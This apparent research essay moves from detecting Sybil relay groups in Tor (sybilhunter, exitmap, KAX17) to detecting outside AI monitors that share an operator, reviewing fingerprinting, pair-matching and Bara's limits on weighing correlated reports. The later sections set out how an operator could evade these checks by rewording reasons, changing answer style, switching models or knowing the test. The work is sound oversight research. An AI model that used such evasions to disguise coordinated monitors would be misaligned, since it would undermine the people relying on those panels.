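Exitmap is a separate tool that sends test traffic through every exit relay and checks what comes back. For example, it can fetch a website's security certificate through each exit and compare it with the real one. If the certificates differ, someone is intercepting the connection. Winter and colleagues added tests for exits that altered web pages or weakened encryption. Between August 2014 and January 2016 they found 251 malicious exits, which the Tor Project then blocked.

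Exitmap does not check how a relay is configured, so an operator cannot defeat it by disguising the configuration. But a relay that only records traffic will pass every test, and so will one that attacks only selected users. In February 2015, one group of relays began to interfere only with connections that appeared to come from Tor Browser. A test that did not imitate the browser would have missed them.

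### What the two tools found

Winter and colleagues describe 20 groups in detail. The table lists some of them with the methods that could detect each one. It counts relays by fingerprint, so a relay that changed its key is counted more than once.

| Group | Peak | Fingerprints | Apparent purpose | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LizardNSA | December 2014 | 4,615 | Disruption | Churn, uptime |
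| Amazon EC2 | February 2013 | 1,424 | Research | Fingerprint changes, churn, uptime |
| trotsky | October 2010 | 649 | Hijacked home computers | Neighbour search |
| FDCservers | March 2014 | 264 | Experiment in unmasking users | Churn, uptime |
| rewrite, one group | April 2015 | 71 | Bitcoin theft | Uptime, exitmap |
| rewrite, three groups | June 2015 to January 2016 | 55, 8 and 42 | Bitcoin theft | Exitmap only |
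| redirect, three groups | January to March 2015 | 26, 17 and 24 | Possibly theft of Bitcoin logins | Exitmap only |

The largest group was also the easiest to catch. In December 2014, when the whole network had several thousand relays, somebody started 4,615 more in Google's cloud, and someone soon claimed responsibility on a Tor mailing list. Tor's directory authorities began rejecting the relays after about ten hours. New relays had to wait 96 hours before they could hold the contact details of hidden services, so none of the 4,615 ever held any.

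Tor can take months to find a group of relays even when the clues are plain. The FDCservers relays were in two blocks of addresses, and most ran the same operating system and version of Tor. Their operators, reportedly researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, were sending hidden signals through the network to link users with the hidden services those users looked up. The operators had 63 relays and added 58 more on 30 January 2014. Tor blocked the relays on 8 July, more than five months later.

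Sybilhunter did worst against the groups that tampered with users' traffic. Its methods missed six of the seven such groups in the paper's table, and only exitmap found those six. The operators sybilhunter caught most easily were often pranksters or researchers, who had less reason to hide than thieves.

### Why the accuracy figures are too high

Winter and colleagues tested the neighbour search by giving it one member of a known group of *n* relays and asking for the *n* − 1 most similar relays. They defined accuracy as the share of these that belonged to the group. Because the search always returns *n* − 1 relays, every member it misses (a false split) is replaced by an unrelated relay (a false merge). With a group of 41 and an accuracy of 0.5, it returns 20 members and 20 unrelated relays, which the authorities would wrongly expel if they removed everything on the list.

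The first test used the families that operators had declared by October 2015, and 66% of the searches were perfect. The second used groups that exitmap had detected carrying out identical attacks. None of those searches was perfect, and 59% scored between 0.3 and 0.6.

Declared families make the search look more effective than it is, because their operators have no reason to hide the connection and often configure their relays identically on purpose. One family called its relays AccessNow000 to AccessNow009 and gave them adjacent addresses and the same contact information. An attacker can choose unrelated names and rent servers from different companies.

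Even the results on malicious groups are probably too favourable, since the test could include only groups that somebody had already found. The search also started with the number of relays to look for, which an investigator with one bad relay would not know.

For the same reason, Winter and colleagues could not give a false-negative rate, the share of Sybil groups that the tool misses. Calculating it requires knowing how many groups existed. A tool that finds 20 groups has missed none if there were only 20, but 90% if there were 200, and the investigator cannot tell from the archive which is the case.

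The Tor Project already used a script that sends an alert when at least 50 new relay fingerprints appear in one consensus, compared with a median of six. Over the nine years it would have raised 47 alerts, all apparently worth investigating. But an attacker who adds 40 relays in a typical hour would not trigger an alert, because the total would be only about 46. In their talk proposal, Winter and colleagues wrote that investigators had discovered the known attacks because the attackers were careless, and warned of a "trickling attack" that adds relays slowly.

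### The redirect relays

One such slow attack had already begun in May 2014, when two exit relays joined Tor and interfered with visits to Bitcoin websites. Some of these sites accepted an unencrypted connection and then redirected visitors to an encrypted login page. The relays altered this redirect to send visitors to an imitation of the site, perhaps to steal their login details. More relays joined over the following months, and the group had grown to 26 by January 2015, when exitmap exposed it and Tor blocked it. A second group of 17 relays then surfaced, and after Tor blocked it, a third group of 24 surfaced.

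Sybilhunter found none of the three groups. The relays had joined too gradually to affect the churn rate. They used several different ports, Tor versions and bandwidth settings, and their nicknames followed no obvious pattern. Winter and colleagues knew the relays belonged together only because they all carried out the same attack.

When several relays carry out the same unusual attack, that is strong evidence that they share an attacker, but not necessarily an operator. Winter and colleagues could not rule out that someone had broken into relays belonging to other people, or had altered the traffic after it left them. The evidence also existed only because the relays attacked openly. If they had behaved well until a chosen day, neither tool would have connected them before then.

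### KAX17

The most serious case since then is a group that the researcher nusenu named KAX17. According to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays*, it was active by 2017 and ran more than 900 of the network's 9,000 to 10,000 relays at its peak. It rented servers in data centres around the world, on more than 50 separately managed networks, so Tor's rule against choosing two neighbouring addresses gave little protection. It also declared no relay families.

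At one point, a user had a 16% chance of entering Tor through a KAX17 guard, a 35% chance of passing through one of its middle relays, and up to a 5% chance of leaving through one of its exits. If those figures held at the same time and users' software chose the positions independently, KAX17 was at both ends of up to 0.8% of connections. Because users keep the same guard for a long time, the risk would have fallen mainly on about one user in six, who would have had KAX17 at both ends of up to one connection in 20.

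In 2019, nusenu noticed a pattern among relays that gave no contact information, and eventually traced it back to 2017. Missing contact information is weak evidence by itself, since many honest operators leave it out too. But some of the group's early relays listed an email address that someone had also used to join a Tor mailing list and argue against removing the group's relays.

The Tor Project had seen other signs without connecting them. In *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*, gk (2022) recounts that staff noticed in December 2020 that dozens of relays were joining at exactly midnight on the first of each month and then slowly disappearing. Sybilhunter looks for this kind of synchronised behaviour, but staff suspected a bug in the relay hibernation feature. In September 2021 they saw new relays that seemed to have one operator but declared no family and gave no contact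 details. The authorities rejected them, but similar relays kept replacing them. At the end of October, an anonymous user's tip helped staff identify the main group. Both the monthly arrivals and the replacements then stopped, so gk thinks it fair to assume that KAX17 was behind both.

By then, the group had been running for about four years. The Tor Project blamed itself for investing too little in detection tools, for a lack of trust among the people involved, and above all for a shortage of staff and money. Nobody has publicly established who ran KAX17 or what they used its relays for. An academic experiment seemed unlikely to nusenu, because researchers usually run fewer than 100 relays for a limited time, give contact details, and don't replace relays that Tor has removed.

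### The relays hijacked in October 2026

On 2 October 2026, a single attacker began using 333 exit relays, about a tenth of all exits, to intercept traffic. The relays belonged to existing operators, at least one of them a veteran, and had not joined Tor as a group. The attacker had broken into the operators' servers in August.

KABA's *How I got over 300 Tor exit nodes removed* (2026) describes how its author found the relays. That Friday morning, the author logged in to their own server over SSH, a protocol for controlling computers remotely, and saw a warning that the server's key did not match the expected one. Something was intercepting the connection. The author then used exitmap to connect from one server to another through each of Tor's roughly 3,000 exits. The sending server checked the key it received, and the receiving server checked where the connection came from. Only about a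 dozen exits delivered a false key. More than 300 others left the connection intact but sent it through the same 12 machines, which was enough to identify them. On Sunday the authorities marked the relays as bad exits, so users' software stopped using them as exits.

Identity checks would not have helped here, because the relays did have many different, honest operators. The attacker had had access for two months before the relays started intercepting traffic in October. Once they did, the test was decisive because they all depended on the same few machines.

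### Removal by majority vote

People decide what to do with the evidence from these tools. The Tor Project's Network Health team watches the network and receives reports from volunteers. It first tries to resolve the problem with the operator, who may have forgotten to declare a family. If that fails, or if a relay is plainly malicious, the team recommends action, but Tor's staff cannot remove a relay themselves. A majority of the directory authorities must agree to drop the relay from the consensus or to mark it so that users don't rely on it as an exit.

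In 2016, a majority was five of the eight authorities. Dejaeghere and colleagues count nine today, so a majority is still five. Trusted volunteers from Tor's community run most of the authorities. An attacker who adds a thousand relays gets no vote on removing them, because running a relay does not make someone an authority.

The authorities can reject relays without proof of an attack. In November 2021 they rejected roughly 600, in what appears to have been the main KAX17 removal. *Recent rejection of relays* (Koppen, 2021) states that there was no evidence these relays had attacked anyone. Most were middle relays, and their ability to attack users from that position was reason enough to remove them. Waiting for proof would have left users exposed, but removing relays on suspicion reduces the network's bandwidth and may punish honest operators. One forum user called removing relays because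 nobody knew who ran them "a dangerous path". The Tor Project replied that being unknown was not, and would not become, sufficient grounds for removal.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the authorities grouped the right relays together. When asked what the relays had done, Koppen declined to give details because they would help attackers avoid detection next time, and pointed to Tor's published criteria for rejecting relays. The authorities rely on the Network Health team to assess suspicious relays, so if the team wrongly links two operators, all nine authorities may base their votes on the same mistake.

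## Grouping AI monitors by configuration, timing and writing style

A company that accepts monitors from outside operators can look for the same kinds of similarities that investigators look for among Tor relays. The company also chooses the cases, so it can send every monitor the same case at the same moment and compare the answers.

The table sets signals from Tor beside their counterparts in a panel of AI monitors. "Proposed" marks counterparts that follow by analogy with Tor.

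| Signal in Tor | Counterpart among AI monitors | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar configuration | Same declared model, same endpoint (the address that receives requests) or same output format | Proposed |
| Similar nicknames | Account names that differ only in a number | Tried on Moltbook agents, with no list of owners to check against |
| Online at the same hours | Active in the same ten-minute periods | Tried on Moltbook agents, with no list of owners to check against |
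| Restarts and updates at the same time | Shared outages, or several monitors changing their behaviour on one day | Proposed |
| No counterpart in sybilhunter | Similar response times | Tested as a way to distinguish models |
| Many relays joining at once | Accounts created together | Proposed |
| Test traffic | Planted cases with known answers | Set tasks can identify models; grouping monitors by their verdicts is proposed |
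| Search for relays that resemble a known bad one | Comparison of written replies | Tested on chatbots and scam accounts |

Suppose the nine monitors that voted on deleting the backups came from outside the company. The company would start with records it can collect for free: what each operator declares, when each account opened, and when each monitor responds or stops responding. It would then send all nine the same cases, including some with known answers, and ask for written reasons, because a one-word verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" has no writing style to compare.

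The company can use the monitors' written replies to estimate which model each one runs and to score how similar each pair is. It then links pairs that score above a chosen threshold and puts linked monitors into groups. If a group is large enough to change the result of a vote, the company collects more replies from its members before acting on it.

Planted cases can show both how accurate and how strict a monitor is. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) compared models that rated the risk posed by merchants and found that some were consistently harsher than others, with biases from −0.33 to +0.77 points. A company could therefore compare its monitors' strictness as well as their writing style.

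### Names and activity on Moltbook

The closest thing to a field trial is a study of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of public activity by 27,270 agents for signs that one owner ran several of them. They looked for identical posts under different names, names that differed only by a number, activity at the same times, and agents that replied to themselves.

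Each pair of agents was compared by dividing the number of ten-minute windows in which both were active by the number in which at least one was. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, was above 0.5 for 160 pairs. The highest was 0.953, for two agents called VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, which were both active in 61 of the 64 windows in which at least one was. The largest family of names consisted of 141 numbered variants of "coalition_node_".

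In all, 3,734 agents (13.7%) showed at least one sign. Zhang and colleagues go beyond their evidence in concluding that nearly one agent in seven belonged to a coordinated campaign. The total includes 1,183 agents that had replied to their own posts, which is not evidence of a second agent. Excluding the agents that showed only this sign could lower the share to as little as 9.4%.

The other signs also have innocent explanations. The most repeated post, a command for minting a digital token, appeared 2,411 times under 136 names, but separate owners who wanted the token could have posted it. Activity on Moltbook peaked during North American and European business hours, so agents whose owners share a time zone will tend to be active at the same times. Only 20 agents showed three or more signs. Moltbook's own table of owners could have shown which groups were real, but Zhang and colleagues worked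 from an archive of public data.

Anthropic linked accounts that it says the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used to collect Claude's answers. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described more than 150,000 exchanges, with synchronised traffic and identical patterns across accounts. But the accounts also shared payment methods, and Anthropic had their internet addresses, so the case doesn't show how well timing works alone. An overseer usually has less information than Anthropic had, because it sees a monitor's verdicts but not its operator's payment details.

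Response times can also help identify a model. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that an eavesdropper can distinguish models by the timing and size of their encrypted messages. However, the type of prompt also affects timing, and the servers that run the model may too. Two unrelated monitors that use the same vendor may have similar delays, fail in the same outage and change on the same day when the vendor updates its model. Unrelated Tor relays similarly disappeared together after Heartbleed.

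### Model attribution and pair matching

Researchers often use the word "fingerprinting" for two different tests of written replies. *Model attribution* identifies which model from a list of known candidates produced a set of replies. *Pair matching* decides whether two sets of replies come from the same model and prompt, without naming either. Neither test needs a watermark, a signal that a developer deliberately adds to a model or its output. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that without a watermark, conclusions about where a text came from are generally probabilistic.

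White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) built a version of each test in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*. For attribution, they collected conversations with every candidate model. A program measured features of each conversation, such as reply length and how often certain words, short strings of characters and punctuation marks appeared. A classifier learned from these measurements which habits go with which model, and could then assign a new conversation to one of the candidates. A basic classifier of this kind always picks a candidate, even if the true model is not on the list.

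For pair matching, they trained a program on tens of thousands of pairs of conversations, each pair involving either the same chatbot or two different ones. Their best version was a *cross-encoder*, which processes both conversations together, so it can compare passages across them directly. It scores each new pair, and the investigator sets the minimum score for a match. It can compare two chatbots even if it was trained on neither.

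The two tests support different conclusions. Attribution can show that two monitors run the same model, but not that they have the same operator. Separate operators may rent the model from the same vendor, as the three banks that screen payments do.

A shared prompt is stronger evidence of a shared operator, because operators often write their own instructions and keep them private. But two operators may copy the same public template, and one operator can write nine different prompts, so neither test identifies the operator.

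### Linking chatbots through ordinary conversation

White and colleagues used ordinary conversation instead of trick questions so that the chatbots would not detect the test. A "detective" program running on a small Qwen model talked to chatbots built from six models and 40 system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot). This produced 240,000 conversations on 70 topics, including customer support and negotiation.

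Their attribution test identified the right model 98% of the time from a few turns of conversation. It was still 95% accurate at distinguishing gpt-oss-20b from gpt-oss-120b, two sizes of one OpenAI model. Prompts were harder to identify. The test was 91% accurate on average at choosing between two prompts, but less than 80% accurate when one was a paraphrase of the other. With more prompts to choose from, a classifier built on a language model did not get much above 63%. The method also needs about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and prompt, which nobody can collect for prompts that operators keep secret.

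Pair matching avoids that problem. White and colleagues trained the cross-encoder on 15 prompts and tested it on five others. They built every non-matching pair from chatbots that ran the same model and differed only in their prompts, which they considered the hardest case. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that the cross-encoder gives a random true match a higher score than a random non-match. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

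The cross-encoder had an AUC of 0.77 with one pair of conversations, compared with 0.59 for a simple count of shared words. Its AUC rose to 0.83 with five conversations per chatbot and 0.94 with 50. When trained on three of the six models and tested on the other three, it still had an AUC of 0.75 with one pair.

An AUC of 0.94 still leaves many errors when the investigator has to make a yes-or-no decision. At one threshold suggested for 50 conversations, the test finds 76% of true matches and wrongly links 7.3% of non-matches. With one conversation each, it finds 37% of true matches and wrongly links 9.5% of non-matches.

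Short replies are much harder to match. In a smaller test on chatbots running GPT-4.1-nano, the AUC was 0.87 with three turns of conversation but 0.69 with only the first. A monitor that returns a verdict and one paragraph of reasons is closer to the one-turn case, so an overseer should ask follow-up questions.

In another test, GPT-4o-mini rewrote every reply before the comparison. This lowered the AUC by 0.10, but using ten conversations per chatbot raised it back to 0.94. White and colleagues conclude that the cross-encoder relies more on what a chatbot says than on its style. But the disguise was light, because GPT-4o-mini had instructions to keep the meaning and order of the replies.

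They also tried the method on real services, holding 50 conversations with each of five airlines' chatbots. They then replaced the airlines' names and the travel details and removed the first turn. The AUC was 0.87 on the smallest samples and 0.93 on the largest. The five chatbots may have differed in model, prompt and software, which would make them easier to tell apart than chatbots that differ only in their prompts.

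The last test used conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.81 when White and colleagues removed messages that a scammer had repeated across conversations, though in a real investigation those messages would be some of the best evidence. Two conversations counted as a match if they came from the same account, so the test measured how consistently one account behaves and not whether two accounts belong to one operator, which is what an overseer needs to know.

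### Identifying a model when its prompt is unknown

Attribution is harder when an operator's private instructions change how the model writes. *LLMmap* (2024), an early method, puts a fixed set of questions to a service, chosen to bring out differences between models, and passes the answers to a trained classifier. Model equality testing, also from 2024, compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. If answers differ more between the two sources than within a single source, the models are probably different. White and colleagues note that model equality testing relies on ten answers to each of 25 prompts, and it did poorly on their conversations, with an AUC of 0.60.

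*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested both methods on 12 models, each running under 18 different system prompts. The task was to pick the right model from 27 candidates, so a random guess would be right 3.7% of the time. When the reference answers came from models with one general-purpose prompt, LLMmap was right in 36.6% of cases and model equality testing in 7.5%. One safety filter also flagged three of LLMmap's eight questions as attempts to manipulate the model, and another flagged four.

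AdaptPrint, their own method, was right in 80.6% of cases. Instead of using fixed questions, it has a language model write one that suits the service. For a monitor, this could be a question about how to decide whether a backup is still needed. AdaptPrint then compares the service with each candidate in three ways:

- It asks the candidate the same question and compares the two answers.
- It gives the candidate the first part of the service's answer, asks it to continue, and compares the result with the rest of the real answer.
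- It asks the service a follow-up question, puts the same question to the candidate with the service's earlier answer as context, and compares the replies.

The second and third comparisons help because the service's own answer reflects its hidden prompt, so a candidate that continues from that answer starts in a similar position. Each comparison combines similarity of meaning with overlap in short word sequences, and AdaptPrint picks the candidate with the highest total. It was right in 56% to 66% of cases with one initial question. The 80.6% result used three initial questions and cost an average of about four cents per service. Services that switch between models from one question to the next can still defeat it.

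An operator may also have trained a standard model further before using it as a monitor. In 12 trials with two modified versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, AdaptPrint named the original model eight times. In a similar test in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), LLMmap ranked the correct original model first for five of 22 models.

### Monitors that use tools

Some monitors open files or run tests before they vote, and the order of these actions can also identify the model. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving coding agents three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In the first task, the agent fixes a bug, with or without an instruction to run the tests afterwards. In the second, a test run either works normally or fails once for a temporary reason. In the third, the supplied tests either match or contradict the instructions.

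Models often reach the same solution by different steps. On the first task, DeepSeek V4-Pro inspected the file, edited it and replied, while Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it and MiniMax M3 ran the tests. Wang and colleagues took 272 measurements from each set of six runs and compared them with measurements from earlier runs by known models. Among 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, they identified the right one 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools.

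Model equality testing scored between 67% and 81% on the same 24 models, well ahead of LLMmap, although it had come last in Li and colleagues' comparison. The results probably differ because Wang and colleagues collected their reference answers under the same harness as the answers they were testing, while Li and colleagues' references came from models with other prompts. An overseer who doesn't know how an outside monitor is set up is in the same position as Li and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' own method also needs separate references for each harness, and they did not test it on unknown harnesses.

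Outside monitors may also run models that the overseer has never tested. When Wang and colleagues kept references for only 16 models, their method identified 71% to 76% of samples from those models, but it also mistook 12% to 15% of samples from four unfamiliar models for one of the 16. Calibrating it differently reduced these mistakes to 2.5%, but then it identified only 59% of samples from the known models.

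### From linked pairs to groups

Small error rates matter more as a panel grows, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the panel's size. Nine monitors make 36 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. If a marketplace offers 100 monitors, each from a different operator, a test that wrongly links 5% of non-matching pairs will produce about 248 false links, tying each monitor to about five others on average.

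Single-linkage clustering, the method in sybilhunter, joins two groups after a single match between them. If the errors are independent, the 248 false links will join about 99 of the 100 monitors into one group. A monitor stays separate only if all 99 of its comparisons are correct, which has a probability of 0.95⁹⁹, or 0.6%. An overseer would conclude that one operator ran almost the whole marketplace.

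Real copies are hard to pick out among so many false links. If ten of the 100 monitors are copies with the same prompt, they form 45 true pairs. At White and colleagues' error rates for 50 conversations, the test would correctly link about 34 of these pairs and falsely link about 358 others, so fewer than one link in eleven would be real.

A stricter threshold reduces false links but misses more copies. Single linkage stops joining most of the panel once each monitor has fewer than one false link on average, which for 100 monitors requires a false-positive rate below about 1%. To expect fewer than one false link in the whole panel, the rate must be below 0.02% for 100 monitors, or below 2.8% for nine.

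Finding the threshold that gives an error rate as low as 0.02% takes a lot of data. White and colleagues tested 4,200 non-matching pairs, and would expect less than one error among them at that rate. Those pairs also came from only five prompts and six models, so they cover at most 60 different pairings of chatbots.

Complete linkage is a strict clustering rule that joins two groups only if every member of one matches every member of the other. With 100 separate monitors and a 5% false-positive rate, four monitors would all falsely match one another in only about 6% of panels. But the rule also breaks up real groups. If the test finds 76% of true matches, it has about a five-in-a-million chance of finding all 45 matches among ten copies of the same monitor.

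Requiring a monitor to match about half of a group works much better than requiring it to match only one member or all of them. If an investigator suspects a particular group of ten and keeps only monitors that match at least five of the others, then at White and colleagues' rates for 50 conversations, each real copy has a 96% chance of staying in. The chance that any of the 90 outsiders would qualify is about 3%. An investigator can find groups to test with average linkage, which joins two groups according to the average score between their members.

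An overseer can also collect new replies from the pairs that matched and test them again. If the errors are due to chance, a second test with a 5% false-positive rate would reduce the 248 false links to about 12. Retesting helps much less if two monitors really do write alike, because new samples will only confirm the resemblance. This can happen when their operators rent the same model and use the same public template.

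Errors can also concentrate on a few models. AdaptPrint identified most of its 12 target models correctly under at least ten of the 18 prompts, but it failed under at least half for one long-winded model, mimo-v2.5. In such cases, a different kind of evidence is more useful than more writing samples. Two monitors that write alike and opened their accounts within the same minute are more suspicious than two that write alike in 100 conversations instead of 50. Similar response times add less, because a shared vendor could explain both the timing and the writing.

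Sorting the panel by model first reduces the number of comparisons. If the 100 monitors are spread evenly over five models, only 950 pairs share a model, and a 5% error rate gives about 48 false links instead of 248. If each monitor's model is identified correctly, sorting excludes no pairs of copies, since copies run the same model by definition. But it would miss an operator who runs a different model under each name.

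## Why reports and behaviour cannot prove independence

Comparing monitors can show that some of them belong together, but it cannot prove that the rest are independent. An operator can disguise its monitors. Even when nobody is hiding anything, copies and independent monitors can send exactly the same reports, which should be weighted differently in the two cases.

### Two monitors that agree

Suppose two monitors are each right 70% of the time, both vote that a deletion is safe, and the company had thought it equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the votes. If the second monitor copied the first, its vote adds no evidence, and the company should be 70% sure that the deletion is safe. If the two judged independently, the odds that it is safe are 49 to 9, and the company should be about 84.5% sure. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proved that no rule that uses only the two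 reports can give the right level of confidence in both cases.

The proof is short. Let *p* be the accuracy of each monitor. Under copying, the correct confidence after two "safe" votes is *p*. Under independence, both monitors vote "safe" with probability *p*² if the deletion is safe and (1 − *p*)² if it isn't, so the correct confidence is *p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]. The company sees two "safe" votes either way, so its rule must give the same number, *q*, in both cases. The distances from *q* to the two correct answers add up to at least the gap between those answers. At least one of the distances is therefore half the gap or more:

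δ(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) / (2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²])

With *p* = 0.7, the gap is about 0.145 and the unavoidable error is about 0.072. The company can achieve this error by always answering 77.2%, which is too high for copies and too low for independent monitors. Choosing *q* at random doesn't help, because the average distances satisfy the same inequality. Bara also gives the rule the value of *p*, so the error doesn't come from uncertainty about how good the monitors are.

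The same argument gives larger errors for larger panels. In the vote on the backups, the correct confidence is 98.6% if all nine monitors are independent, 70% if five are copies and 50% if those five are hostile. If a rule based only on the votes can't distinguish the independent panel from the one with copies, it must be wrong by at least 14 percentage points in one of those two cases. If it can't distinguish the independent panel from the one with hostile monitors, it must be wrong by at least 24 points in one of them.

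A company that has some idea how common copying is can average over the possibilities, but its estimate has to come from somewhere other than the two reports. Suppose it thinks copying and independence are equally likely before two monitors vote. Copies always agree, while independent monitors with 70% accuracy agree 58% of the time, so agreement raises the probability of copying to 63%. The company should then be about 75% sure that the deletion is safe. That is the best answer given its starting beliefs, but it is too high if the monitors are copies and too low if they are independent.

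A long record of votes helps more. Two independent monitors with 70% accuracy have only a 0.4% chance of agreeing ten times in a row, so exact copies are soon easy to detect. But copies with some randomness in their answers sometimes disagree, and honest monitors that share a blind spot agree more often than independent ones would. A record also cannot expose a hostile operator who runs different models and replaces their verdicts only once.

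Bara calls a report an "epistemic Sybil" if it adds no information about the true answer beyond what the earlier reports contain. The definition does not depend on who sent the report or how it is worded, so an honest summary can qualify. The theorem implies that a rule that uses only the reports cannot both ignore every epistemic Sybil and give independent agreement its full weight.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

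Bara then measured how overconfident a computer program's conclusions become when it treats reports that share a source as independent. The sources in these experiments were documents, not operators. In this sense, nine monitors on a panel that read the same server log share a source even if nine unrelated companies run them.

In more than 20,000 calls, a small language model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so it could not know the answers from its training. Each memo gave the revenue of one business segment directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure. The model had to work out the total. Its answers differed from the companies' true revenue because the memos were somewhat inaccurate and because the model sometimes made arithmetic mistakes.

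A program then combined several answers into one estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report per company, the intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports from the same memo, a program that treated them as independent narrowed its intervals as if it had 32 separate memos. Those intervals contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time.

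Adding reports did not make the naive program's intervals less reliable when the reports had separate sources. Its intervals were right 40.0% of the time with 16 reports from one memo and 92.7% of the time with 16 reports from 16 memos. The latter rate was the same as for a program that was given the source memo of each report.

Knowing the source solved only part of the problem. When all the reports came from one memo, the better-informed program's intervals were right between 85.0% and 94.0% of the time, depending on the number of reports. The program assumed that the model made unrelated mistakes each time it read the memo. But errors across repeated readings had a correlation of 0.719, so the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way.

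This correlation limits what repeated readings can add. If σ² is the variance of the memo's error, ν² the variance of the reading error and γ the correlation between readings, the average of *m* readings has an error variance of

σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/*m*

Only the last term shrinks as *m* grows. The memo's own error remains, and so does the part of the reading error that all the readings share. True revenue averaged about 500 in Bara's units, and the typical error of one reading was about 96. Averaging 32 readings reduced that error only to about 87, but it should have fallen to about 52 if the reading errors had been independent.

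Bara tested the correlated version after the simpler one had failed, which would normally be a reason for caution. But the estimate of 0.719 came from 100 companies that were not used in the main test, and the formula's predictions then fell within the margin of error for every number of reports from 1 to 32. The intervals produced by a program that used the formula were right between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time.

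If every monitor on a panel reads the same log, and that log wrongly lists a vital backup as a duplicate, no number of monitors can correct the error from the log alone. Bara states the general principle that reports based only on a piece of evidence cannot together contain more information about the truth than the evidence does. This follows from a standard result in information theory. A second monitor may still notice something in the log that the first missed. A monitor may also know something relevant from its training, which counts as a further source, but copies of one model share that source.

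### Similar wording and shared sources

If reports with a common source looked alike, an overseer could find them by comparing the text. Bara tested one such method, which turned the written reasons in each report into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The method grouped reports whose embeddings were close enough and counted each group as one source.

The test varied sources and wording separately for 200 fictional companies. For each company, four reports came either from one memo or from four different memos. Another program then replaced the written reasons with text from templates that made the four reports sound either alike or different. The revenue estimates stayed the same, so the new wording changed nothing relevant to the answer.

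Making the reports sound different raised the average number of groups the method found by 1.425. Increasing the number of true sources from one to four raised it by only 0.040, which was indistinguishable from zero. When four reports from one memo sounded different, the method counted them as several sources and gave overconfident estimates. Its 95% intervals contained the true revenue 12.5 percentage points less often than when the same reports sounded alike.

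Bara also tried every threshold that could change the grouping, and counted false merges among similarly worded reports from different memos and false splits among differently worded reports from one memo. The worse of the two error rates never fell below 84.6%. Merging every report would make it 100%, so even the best threshold was not much better than that.

These figures show how far wording can mislead such a method, but they don't measure how often it does. The templates ignored the original reasons, so the new text carried no clue to the source, and a method that read only that text had almost no chance of finding it. Ordinary replies do carry clues, as White and colleagues found when they matched chatbots through conversation. Bara accepts that similarity can be evidence of a common source, and calls the wording a deliberately artificial stress test. All the experiments used one small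 model and one kind of synthetic document, so the exact numbers may not hold for other models or for monitors' judgements.

The artificial wording is still a fair model of an adversary, because an operator who controls five monitors can rewrite their reasons before sending them, just as Bara's program did. The opposite mistake can happen without an adversary. Five honest monitors that find the same flaw in a proposed deletion may describe it in much the same words, and a method that merges similar reports would discard their real agreement.

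### Matching disguised prompts

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of whether shared instructions can be detected from a chatbot's answers. A company's system prompt can be valuable, and someone who extracts it can use it in a rival product. The study tested whether the owner could recognise such a clone from its answers alone.

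The owner puts the same questions to its own chatbot and to the suspect, three times each, and averages the embeddings of the answers to each question. It then checks whether the suspect's answers are closer to the original's than those of a chatbot with an unrelated prompt from the same field. Chen and colleagues tried this on eight tasks with models from four families (Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen) and collected 288,000 responses. The clones used paraphrases of the original prompts.

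The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the clone ran the same model, and 0.725 when they ran different models. An operator who gives every monitor the same instructions but a different model is therefore harder, but still possible, to detect. The method did no better than guessing in 11 of the 128 combinations of task and models. Five of those failures came from a mistake in loading one of the datasets.

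Rewriting the prompt more heavily did not prevent detection. Even after GPT-4o-mini completely rewrote the prompts, the AUC stayed at 0.889 or higher on all six tasks in that test, which used Claude for both chatbots. The method compares answers, and a reworded prompt with the same purpose still produces similar answers.

Changing the style of the answers was far more effective on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which takes only a short answer. A small change of style reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, close to guessing. The same change made no real difference on a set of exam questions (0.855 to 0.863). Chen and colleagues tried only a few changes on two tasks, so other changes may work on longer answers.

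A monitor that returns only a verdict and a sentence of explanation is producing the kind of text that was easiest to disguise.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that if each question alone points to the clone 78.6% of the time, a majority vote over 25 questions would detect it more than 99.9% of the time. This applies Condorcet's calculation to questions instead of voters, and it likewise assumes that errors are independent. They acknowledge that questions from one task are somewhat correlated. If a change of style affects all 25 answers in the same way, the majority will be wrong for the same reason as the individual questions.

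They recommend using the method to check a particular suspicion and advise against using it where adversaries may know about it. An overseer who used it to screen a whole panel for hostile operators would be going against this advice.

### Evaders who know the test

In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters whether an evader knows the test when the test is LLMPrint, a method for deciding whether a model derives from a particular open model. The tester needs a copy of the original model to prepare about 300 prompts on which it is slightly more likely to output one word than another, such as "cat" rather than "dog". A modified version of the original should keep most of these preferences, while an unrelated model should match only some of them by chance.

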